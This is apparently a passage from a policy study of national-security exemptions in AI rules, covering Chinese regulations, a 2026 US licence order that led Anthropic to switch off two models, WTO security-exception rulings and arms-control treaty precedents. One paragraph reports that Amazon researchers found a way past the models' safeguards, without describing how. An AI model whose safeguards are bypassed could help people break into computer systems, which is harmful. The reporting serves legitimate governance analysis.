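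Article 2 of the Chinese measures excludes internal tools through its definition of scope. The measures deal largely with harmful content, and an internal tool cannot spread a false rumour to millions of people. The drafters also wanted companies to be able to experiment. Article 2 alone does not show that they set out to protect the security services. The exclusion is still broader than under the American rules, because an agency does not have to show any connection with national security, so even a tax office's internal model falls outside the measures.

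Other Chinese laws reach some of this internal use. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies, but a state body need not tell people that it is processing their data if telling them would impede its work. The Data Security Law of the same year leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and outsiders can see little of those rules.

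New legislation could change this. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could apply before a service opens to the public, covering development and internal testing that the 2023 measures leave out. But the announcement is only a plan, and whether the new law covers state and military use will depend on its article on scope. The Data Security Law suggests that the army may again be treated separately.

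In China, national security is a reason to regulate companies more. The 2023 measures prohibit AI-generated content that endangers national security and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

### Security as a power over companies

The United States showed in June 2026 how far such a power can reach without a law on AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reconstructs the events. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about a day, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could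 comply only by turning both models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June.

The government may have had good reason to act quickly, since a model without working safeguards could help people break into computer systems. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding. Rasser takes no position on whether the government was right about the danger, but wants Congress to create an agency to test such claims and choose proportionate remedies.

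The legal basis is also doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control law and its rules on giving foreigners access to American technology. When someone abroad types a question to a model on an American server, the software stays in the country and only the answer leaves. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

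The government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models might have provided a more orderly procedure, but Trump had ordered it only ten days before Lutnick's letter. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It is easy to defend secrecy about how the government tests for a dangerous capability, but harder to defend secrecy about which models need a review, because developers cannot plan for a rule they have not seen. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and after the June shutdown a company might well hesitate to test whether it can refuse.

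## Who decides whether national security is really at stake?

A government's claim that a measure protects its security may be true, exaggerated or a pretext for helping its own companies. Who can judge the claim depends on how the security clause is worded and whether any court may hear the dispute. International courts worked out their answers in older disputes about mined harbours, a criminal file, lorries and steel.

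### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

In early 1984 the United States mined Nicaragua's ports, and in May 1985 it imposed a trade embargo. A 1956 treaty between the two countries guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation but allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN court for disputes between states, ruled that it could decide whether the American measures qualified. The court noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, allows security measures that a state "considers necessary". The 1956 treaty said only "necessary", so the American government's opinion did not settle the matter.

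In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice asked whether it was reasonable to see a risk to American security and whether the measures taken were necessary, not just useful. It held that mining Nicaragua's ports could not possibly qualify as necessary. It also rejected the security justification for the trade embargo, for lack of evidence. President Reagan had declared Nicaragua's policies an extraordinary threat on the day he imposed the embargo, but those policies had been the same for four years. The United States had stopped taking part in the case, so the Court had little other evidence to consider.

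A clause with the word "considers" came before the Court in *Djibouti v. France*. Djibouti had asked France for its 35-volume file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A 1986 convention obliged the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained documents from the intelligence services.

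In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice reviewed France's refusal to send a file. The judges accepted that France had very wide discretion but held that it must exercise that discretion in good faith. They checked that the right official had made the decision and that her reasons were of a kind the clause allowed, but not whether sending the file would really have harmed France. They upheld the refusal even though, as they remarked, her note did not make clear why France could not send part of the file. *Declaration of Judge Keith* agrees that the Court could examine a state's reasons but calls this power "very limited".

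France lost on a separate point, because the convention required reasons for any refusal and the French ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". The Court said that citing the clause alone would not have been enough either. A brief explanation would have let France show its good faith and might have let Djibouti adjust its request. But France could still rely on the exception, because the convention did not make the exception depend on giving reasons. Drafters who want a duty to give reasons to matter would need to say that a state loses the exception if it gives none.

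Suppose a treaty on testing frontier models had a security exception, and a government relied on it to put an untested model into its air defences. If the exception covered only what is "necessary", a court could ask for evidence of the threat and ask why the model could not go through a two-week test first. If it covered what the government "considers necessary", the court would mainly ask whether the stated reason concerned security and whether the government was sincere. Most governments could meet that standard with a competently written explanation.

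### The test under Article XXI of the GATT

Article XXI combines the word "considers" with a list of situations. Under paragraph (a), a state need not disclose information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which allows action that a state "considers necessary" to protect those interests if the action:

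- (i) relates to nuclear materials;
- (ii) relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment; or
- (iii) is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first formal ruling on point (iii), issued by a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the GATT. Russia had restricted the transport of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that the panel could not review its use of Article XXI. The panel rejected that argument. It admitted that, grammatically, "which it considers" could cover everything that follows, including whether there is an emergency. But it reasoned that the list of situations would then limit nothing, and each member's obligations would depend on its own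 will.

The panel instead divided the decision between itself and Russia:

1. **The situation.** The panel decides objectively whether there is a war or other emergency. An emergency can be actual or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic quarrels are not enough unless they affect defence, military or public-order interests.
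2. **The timing.** The panel also decides objectively whether the state acted during the emergency.
3. **The interests.** The state defines its essential security interests, but in good faith. It may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security. It must describe its interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and in more detail the less the emergency resembles war.
4. **The connection.** The panel asks only whether it is implausible that the measure protects those interests.
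5. **The necessity.** The state alone decides whether it needs the measure.

Russia passed the panel's test, although it disclosed very little. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and sanctions, and its representative said that some information had to stay secret. The panel relied largely on public facts, including a UN General Assembly resolution that recognised an armed conflict, and called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, conclude that the ruling prevents members from deciding alone and lets later panels look for abuse.

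The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. This let Russia, which had annexed Crimea, benefit from a crisis largely of its own making. The panel had good reason to avoid ruling on blame for a war, since trade specialists are badly placed to judge it. But if an AI treaty took the same approach, a government could provoke a confrontation and then cite it to justify deploying an untested model.

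The list of situations in which a security exception applies is the only part that gives a panel much to judge objectively, and drafters can leave it out. The trade agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada brought into force in 2020 allows measures a party "considers necessary" for its essential security, without listing any situations. A panel applying it would have no listed situation, such as an emergency, to check for and would have to rely on the party's duty to act in good faith.

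### Pirated sport and American steel

Two later disputes show where a state can fail this test. Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in June 2017. According to WITA, a trade association, a Saudi company then used sports broadcasts whose regional rights belonged to a Qatari company, which could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue. IRIS Legal Observations' *WTO* reported that a panel found in 2020 that Saudi Arabia had breached the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, both by obstructing civil claims and by bringing no criminal case against the pirate service, beoutQ.

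That agreement has a security exception like the GATT's. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, which the Saudi Gazette emphasised. It also accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client could plausibly be part of cutting off contact with Qatar. The plausibility test is easy to pass, but Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate did not pass it, because a prosecution in Saudi Arabia would not have required contact with Qatar. The exception therefore did not excuse that failure.

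The United States failed at the first step. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and in December 2022 the panels ruled for all four. They found that the United States had not acted in time of war or another emergency, as Third World Network reported. 小林's *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese study of the ruling on China's complaint, explains that the panel required an emergency at least comparable in gravity to war. That seems stricter than the "heightened tension or crisis" in the Russian case.

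### Appealing to a court with no judges

The United States does not accept that panels may make such findings. A statement by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, USTR (2022), rejected the steel rulings and said that the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from Norway's case, argues on grammatical grounds that the reference to an emergency is part of a single description of the action that a member may consider necessary. The text allows that reading, as the panel in the Russian case admitted, but it is hard to see why the drafters would then have listed any situations.

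The United States can avoid the rulings without winning this argument. A panel report takes effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had refused to agree to new members. A government that loses can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, since there are no judges to hear the appeal.

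Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, but nobody was available to hear the appeal, according to a WTO notice reprinted in antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). Saudi Arabia and Qatar ended the dispute in 2022, after restoring relations. When the United States decided to appeal the steel rulings, those disputes were put on hold indefinitely and the tariffs stayed in place, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The United States also said it would ask WTO members for an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI.

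Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported in 2026 that the United States had again stopped members from starting to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. The WTO's General Council later met without making any decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Some members, including China and the EU, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

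The ruling on Russia's transit restrictions favoured Russia, which had relied on the national-security exception. Neither side appealed, so WTO members adopted the ruling. The Saudi and steel rulings, which went at least partly against the governments relying on the exception, never took effect.

### Would American chip controls pass?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, which Chinese companies need to train large AI models. China filed a WTO complaint on 12 December, three days after the steel rulings. Its commerce ministry called the case necessary to defend China's "legitimate interests", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. China cited GATT rules against export restrictions and discrimination between trading partners, as well as WTO agreements on services, investment and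 intellectual property. Export controls restrict exports by design, so the case would probably depend on the security exception.

The dispute seems to have stalled at the first stage, talks between the parties. In January 2026, USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed it as pending, with no entry after 9 February 2023. The last entries are American replies to requests from Russia and Taiwan to join the talks. In its letter to Taiwan, USTR already reserved its position that WTO members cannot litigate national security.

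If a panel did hear the case and followed the test from the Russian dispute, the two sides might argue as follows.

| Condition | The American case | The Chinese case |
|---|---|---|
| The trade supplies a military, even indirectly (panel decides) | Chips sold to a company can train models for the army | Most of the chips go to commercial data centres |
| Or there is an emergency (panel decides) | Tension over Taiwan could lead to war | The two countries trade heavily and their presidents meet; this is nothing like war |
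| The interest is essential security (state decides, in good faith) | Keeping advanced AI out of a rival's weapons | Protecting a commercial lead under another name |
| The measure is plausibly connected (panel checks lightly) | Fewer chips mean slower military AI | Washington has allowed some sales in return for a share of the revenue |
| The measure is necessary (state decides) | Washington considers it so | China has no real argument here |

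The United States needs to satisfy only one of the first two conditions, and military supply is the more promising. Chen and Tozzi (2026) draw the link to military supply in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which urges Washington to rally its partners to keep China from equipment critical to its military ambitions. But armies also buy lorries, steel and office software, so if "indirectly" covered everything an army might eventually use, it would cover most trade. The panel in the Russian case noted that "relating to" elsewhere in the GATT requires a "close and genuine relationship" between a measure and its aim. A ban on selling top-end chips to laboratories that work for the Chinese army should meet that standard, but a ban covering a whole country is harder to justify.

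The steel rulings weakened the emergency argument, but it still has some support. The WTO panel in the Russian case said the American drafters had in mind 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but felt it had to protect itself. A government that expects a war over Taiwan could claim to be in a similar position.

China's best evidence concerns whether the United States is acting in good faith. In August 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips in China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, which is hard to square with treating the chips as a military danger. The United States could reply that those chips were less powerful and that controls can serve both security and commerce. The American case looks slightly stronger, mainly because the test requires only a loose connection between the controls and national security, and lets Washington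 decide whether the controls are necessary.

China has not explained why the case stopped, so any account of its reasons is a guess. It may have decided that a ruling would not be worth much. If China won, the United States could block the result by appealing, and if China lost, a panel would have endorsed the controls. A strict interpretation could also hurt China, which has export controls of its own. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reported in 2026 that China was adding 40 products to a list that requires registration before export.

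### Should a tribunal second-guess a state?

Judges usually know less than the government about the threat, and the government may be unable to tell them more without revealing its sources. Article XXI(a) even lets it withhold the information. The government's intelligence may be wrong, but a panel of three trade specialists is unlikely to find the mistake. If the panel wrongly orders a government to lift its chip controls, that government's country bears the consequences, as in the wartime argument for exemptions. Governments may also disobey such an order, which would weaken the tribunal in ordinary cases too.

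The main argument for review is that without it, a state could use the exception for anything. Other states would then do the same, as in the earlier example of two governments that relabelled their data centres. Defenders of deference can point out that trading states have shown restraint in the past. The panel in the Russian case found that most uses of the emergency clause had involved armed conflict or acute crises, even though no panel had yet enforced the clause's limits. That restraint looks less dependable after the United States imposed steel tariffs on close allies such as Norway.

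These cases favour light review. Most objections about secrecy concern necessity, which the panels leave to the state. The questions they do decide, such as whether there is a war, can often be answered from public facts, and Russia won while disclosing almost nothing. National courts have long reviewed officials' discretion without making the decisions for them. In the Anthropic case, for example, an American appeals court asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Schill and Briese (2009) explore the analogy with national courts as a source of standards for self-judging clauses.

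Light review would be less effective for AI than for trade, however. Exporters notice a tariff or a transit ban at once, but a security agency can often use an AI exemption without anyone outside government noticing. There would also be few public facts to check its reasons against. Security-cleared reviewers could help with the secrecy, but only if the government had to tell them that it was using the exemption.

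The idea of an "emergency" also fits AI poorly. The United States and China could remain in a tense race for years, which a lenient panel might treat as one long emergency. A strict panel might find no emergency even if a government discovered in peacetime that a test would expose a serious weakness in its defences. An AI agreement would probably need its own list of situations in which a government could invoke the exemption.

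### Which AI rules have a tribunal?

International courts can hear a case only if the states involved consent. In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), France accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction only after Djibouti had filed its application, and only for that dispute. Most AI governance texts contain no advance consent to a court's jurisdiction.

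| Text | Who could rule on a security claim? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice, which has already limited similar claims |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No tribunal of its own; the conference of parties can give a non-binding opinion |
| Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva | Nobody yet, since there is no instrument |
| White House Accord, Paris Call, US–China channel | Nobody: none creates a legal duty |
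| American rules for federal agencies (M-25-21) | No court on the basis of the memorandum alone |
| WTO agreements, for trade in chips and AI services | A panel, but the loser can block its ruling by appealing |

Some states have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance for legal disputes in general. Once the Council of Europe convention is in force, this consent might allow a case between two parties that have both given it, for example Norway and Japan. The United States and China have not given this consent.

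The WTO is therefore the only body in the table where China could challenge an American security claim about AI without new American consent. Its panels can rule on whether a chip control breaks trade rules, but not on whether either government has tested its military models.

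## What happened when earlier treaties had similar gaps?

Older treaties on weapons and the climate had gaps much like those in today's AI agreements. In some, the wording allowed a government to do things that other governments objected to. In other treaties, a government broke a rule that clearly applied to it, and nobody had the right to check. A better definition can fix permissive wording, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to lie about what it is doing.

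| Treaty | What a state did or plans to do | Did the wording allow it? | Is the gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | Left military emissions out of targets, or did not show them separately | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear safeguards | Australia, Brazil and South Korea plan to take submarine fuel out of normal inspection | Yes, on conditions | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Russia used an aerosolised drug to end a siege | Disputed | Narrowed in 2021 |
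| Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrawal clause | North Korea left and tested nuclear weapons | Leaving: arguably. Its earlier concealment: no | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | No | No |

### Military emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for industrialised countries. Under a decision adopted with it, emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" did not count towards a country's total, though governments still had to report them separately. The same rule applied to emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping, whether civilian or military. A country therefore had to count emissions from military aircraft training at home, but not from the same aircraft enforcing a UN no-fly zone.

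The United States had asked for much more. *Climate Treaty* (National Security Archive, 1997), an internal American memo, shows that the Pentagon first sought to exempt all military operations and training, and that no other agency supported this. State Department staff preferred to use a decision of the parties rather than a clause in the protocol, partly because a decision would attract less attention. The Pentagon then asked to exempt all multilateral operations and overseas training, and refused to limit the exemption to emergencies. When it later sought a similar exemption from any domestic emissions scheme, it stressed that its mission was unique and often unpredictable.

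Campaigners tend to overstate the exemptions the Pentagon won. Military Emissions Gap, a project that tracks military emissions, describes military reporting as "excluded from the Kyoto Protocol". Burkely Hermann, quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), concludes from the American documents that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the critics wanted. The wording of the exemptions supports Hermann, although the American government interpreted it broadly. Another document in the National Security Archive lists Grenada among the kinds of operation covered, although the UN General Assembly had condemned the 1983 invasion as a violation of international law.

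The United States never ratified the protocol, so the other parties kept an exemption written largely for a country that did not join.

The 2015 Paris Agreement has no such exemption. Every party must submit an inventory of its emissions but need not show the military's share. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), a briefing from the British environmental charity CEOBS, explains that industrialised countries may choose whether to list military fuel separately. Only six countries earned a "fair" score for the accessibility of their data in 2025. According to CEOBS, Russia combines its army's emissions with those of other government agencies, so outsiders cannot separate them.

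None of this violates the agreement. Removing the exemption did little for transparency because the parties did not add a requirement to report military emissions separately. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the exemption or its removal changed how much fuel armies burn.

### Fuel for nuclear submarines

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. They also accept *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Safeguards cover "all peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is military, but it is not a weapon, so the treaty neither bans it nor puts it under inspection.

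Paragraph 14 of the IAEA model safeguards agreement sets out how a state may take material out of safeguards for such a use. The state must inform the agency, promise not to use the material in weapons, and report the amount and composition of the material it has withdrawn. Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

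The drafters deliberately kept the agency's role small. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) describes an early proposal to require approval from the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of some of the member states. The drafting committee dropped it. Committee members argued that since the NPT did not forbid submarine reactors, no government should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked the use.

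No state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement by 2023, half a century after the clause was written. Australia could be the first. In 2021 it announced AUKUS, a plan with Britain and the United States to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil has long been developing its own and is negotiating "special procedures" under a similar clause. South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

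In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) calls the clause a loophole and warns that the three programmes will put thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. Australia's fuel will be weapon-grade. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of such uranium as enough for one bomb, so a thousand kilograms would be enough for forty. Rauf also recalls that South Korea failed to report enrichment and plutonium experiments it carried out between 1982 and 2000.

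The danger in Australia's case is smaller than the amount of uranium suggests. Australia will receive sealed reactors that need no refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or open the cores. Removing the fuel would put a very expensive submarine out of service, which other governments would probably notice. Brazil's fuel will be low-enriched and so less useful for weapons, but Brazil makes it at home. Invoking the clause would also draw attention to a government that wanted a secret bomb.

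China has led the opposition. Rauf reports that after China objected to AUKUS claims that Australia's arrangement would set a standard for everyone, the partners said they would define procedures only for their own programme. In November 2026 China argued that all IAEA members should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate. China's proposal would bring back the political approval that the drafters rejected. China also has an obvious interest in obstructing submarines that American allies might use against it.

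Australia, Britain and the United States have accepted some conditions that the clause does not contain. Britain and the United States may send nuclear material to Australia only after Australia's arrangement with the agency is in place. *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reports that the arrangement will also go to the agency's board "for appropriate action" and that talks were continuing that June. The gap remains open, but how large it is in practice depends on terms that the agency and the three countries have yet to settle.

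### The Moscow theatre siege

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Without this exemption, the treaty would have stopped police from using tear gas.

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosolised anaesthetic related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, into the building and then stormed it. The gas disabled the militants, but 129 hostages died, according to an American statement reported by LatestLY. Many choked or stopped breathing before doctors could treat them.

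Russia could argue that freeing hostages is law enforcement and that the convention does not limit the police to tear gas. Critics could answer that using a chemical is hardly consistent with law enforcement if nobody can control the dose each person breathes. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's decision to use the gas but found that poor planning of the rescue had violated the hostages' right to life. The court applied human-rights law, so it did not settle what the chemical treaty allowed.

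The parties took nineteen years to respond formally. Scientists advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, concluded in 2018 that drugs acting on the central nervous system can have a very low safety margin when used as aerosols. Supporters of a new rule then proposed a decision interpreting the existing text. Russia wanted agreed definitions and a formal amendment, according to a Russian paper quoted by Dando (2020), a British specialist in biological and chemical weapons. Russia could have vetoed an amendment, since a single negative vote can defeat one, while a decision needed the support of only two-thirds of those voting.

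The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which passed by 85 votes to 10, declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The American government said that this effectively ended an exemption that some countries were using to hide work on weapons. But the decision covers only aerosols and only law enforcement, so it leaves open questions such as whether police could fire the same drug in a dart. Russia's envoy told TASS that the decision contradicted the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to name the chemicals it banned. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that the ten countries that voted against the decision may not feel bound by it.

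Of the five gaps, this is the only one the parties have narrowed by reinterpreting the original clause. Reinterpretation suited this gap because Russia had used the gas openly and the dispute was about what the clause meant.

### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A party may leave the NPT "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events.

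*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces the clause to the United States, which said the Senate would not ratify the treaty without it. The clause also reassured Italy and West Germany, which did not want to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely while other countries kept theirs. Egypt proposed tying withdrawal to a breach of the treaty or the supply of nuclear weapons to another state. The final text works like a self-judging clause because it lets the departing government decide whether its reasons justify withdrawal, although the government must state those reasons and other countries can dispute them.

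North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material. According to the International Peace Institute (2010), they asked for samples from two waste sites and then demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that notice just before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with almost immediate effect, arguing that it had already served its notice.

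That argument was weak. As Bunn and Timerbaev point out, North Korea complained of a military exercise and biased inspectors in its 1993 notice, but of President George W. Bush's "axis of evil" speech and a possible American attack in its 2003 letter. If the old notice still counted, North Korea was relying on reasons it had given ten years earlier; otherwise, it owed another three months' notice. But Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, concludes that missing the notice period did not necessarily make the withdrawal invalid. The treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a government has judged its own interests in good faith.

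The other parties never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid. At treaty conferences, the chair kept the country's nameplate out of sight, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a member and removing it would have implied that the withdrawal was valid. Ford, a former American arms-control official, writes that China kept the Security Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Bernama's *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances* (2026) reports that in May 2026 North Korea still insisted that the treaty did not bind it "under any circumstances".

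Inspectors discovered that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear activity. Peh and Park's *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* counts this as a success for the system, even though it could not stop the country from leaving the treaty. Other governments had years of warning before North Korea's first nuclear test, but they had not agreed on what to do about a country that cheated and then claimed a right to withdraw.

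### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

A test based on purpose has advantages. Vaccine makers have to grow dangerous germs, and doctors use some toxins as medicines, so a total ban would have harmed public health. A list of forbidden germs would have missed any that scientists created later.

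The parties knew that the test could be hard to apply. Switzerland pointed out that hardly any equipment is useful only for biological weapons, and reserved the right to decide for itself what was covered. The United States objected that states should not decide this unilaterally, and proposed judging an item by whether its design showed that it could have no other use. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that few items would meet that criterion.

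The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection, while American and British officials thought that biological weapons had limited military value and that small laboratories would be very difficult to monitor. A party could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme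 in 1992.

Tighter wording alone would almost certainly have changed nothing. If the convention had replaced "peaceful purposes" with a precise limit, such as ten litres of anthrax culture per country, the Soviet Union would have broken that limit as clearly as it broke the actual rule, because it was producing agents by the ton and filling weapons with them. The officials who lied about the meat would presumably have lied about how much culture they had, too.

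A right to inspect might have helped, although the Soviet Union might then have refused to sign. Inspectors would also have needed a precise rule to apply. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts said the equipment was for vaccine and defensive research. A limit on quantities would have made that explanation harder to defend, though such limits help only when inspectors can check them.

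The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a rough comparison, since it has a similar purpose test but also requires declarations and inspections. According to the OPCW (2021), states had destroyed over 98 percent of their declared stockpiles under international verification by December 2021. Syria joined in 2013 but hid some of its chemical weapons from inspectors and used sarin again in 2017. Investigators could still visit sites, take samples and publicly contradict the government.

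Attempts to close the gap in the biological treaty failed, and it still has no inspectorate. Britain, Russia and the United States began arranging mutual visits in 1992, but the effort collapsed before anyone had inspected Russia's military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

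### How much carries over to AI?

Biological weapons are the closest match to AI. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a few cells, and an agency can copy a model's weights in hours, so counting what a state declares gives little protection in either case. Purpose is just as hard to establish, because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks in order to protect them can also find weaknesses in another country's. The Soviet case suggests that a ban on "hostile" models would not restrain a determined government unless outsiders could check compliance. Training a frontier model is harder to hide than a fermenter because it takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, although running a finished copy takes far less hardware.

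The submarine clause relies on accounting that does not work for software. Uranium can be in only one place at a time, and safeguards resume when it returns to civilian use. If an army copies a civilian model, the original stays where it was, and the army can retrain its copy within days. But the clause's notice requirement would transfer well. A state has to tell the agency that it is withdrawing material, though it need not reveal how the submarine works. The security exclusions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention impose no such duty.

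The parties to the chemical treaty took nineteen years to narrow one clause. Frontier models become obsolete much faster than that, but the parties' method is still useful. They defined the forbidden use by how a drug reaches people and what it does to them, so the decision automatically covers new drugs of the same kind, and they asked scientists to keep reviewing the subject. An AI rule based on what a system does to people would likewise last longer than one based on a model's name or the computing power used to train it. The parties also had a public disaster to argue about, whereas the failures of a secret AI system may never become public.

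Military emissions are a good precedent for how exemptions affect what governments disclose. Climate reports can hide armies' fuel use, just as US inventories of government AI omit national security systems. The comparison is less useful for judging harm. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a tank or a bus, so a small exemption does limited damage, but a single exempt AI model could cause more harm than all the models the rule covers.

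North Korea needed years to turn its nuclear material into a tested bomb, and inspectors had warned of the danger long before the test. A government that left an AI agreement could already have a working model, trained openly for civilian use while it was a party. It might only need to copy the model to a military network and remove the safeguards. Other governments could then have very little time to prepare, even if the departing government gave the full notice required.

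## Does loose wording lower compliance?

The treaties in these histories are well known partly because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often loose wording makes a difference. Estimating that requires comparing many countries, agreements or companies, which researchers have done mainly for human rights and trade. No published study seems to have measured how a national-security exemption in an AI rule changes what a government does.

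High compliance can mean little, as Downs and colleagues argued, so the most useful studies compare what governments do under firm and loose wording.

### Firm and loose wording in one document

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, made the cleanest comparison. They studied the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN text that calls on every country to create a national human rights institution, an independent public body that can investigate abuses and advise on laws. The text describes some safeguards for these bodies firmly, usually with "shall", and others loosely, usually with "may". Linos and Pegram count wording as loose if it is vague, optional or conditional, such as a state's promise to destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical "as long as this is not inconsistent with its national security needs".

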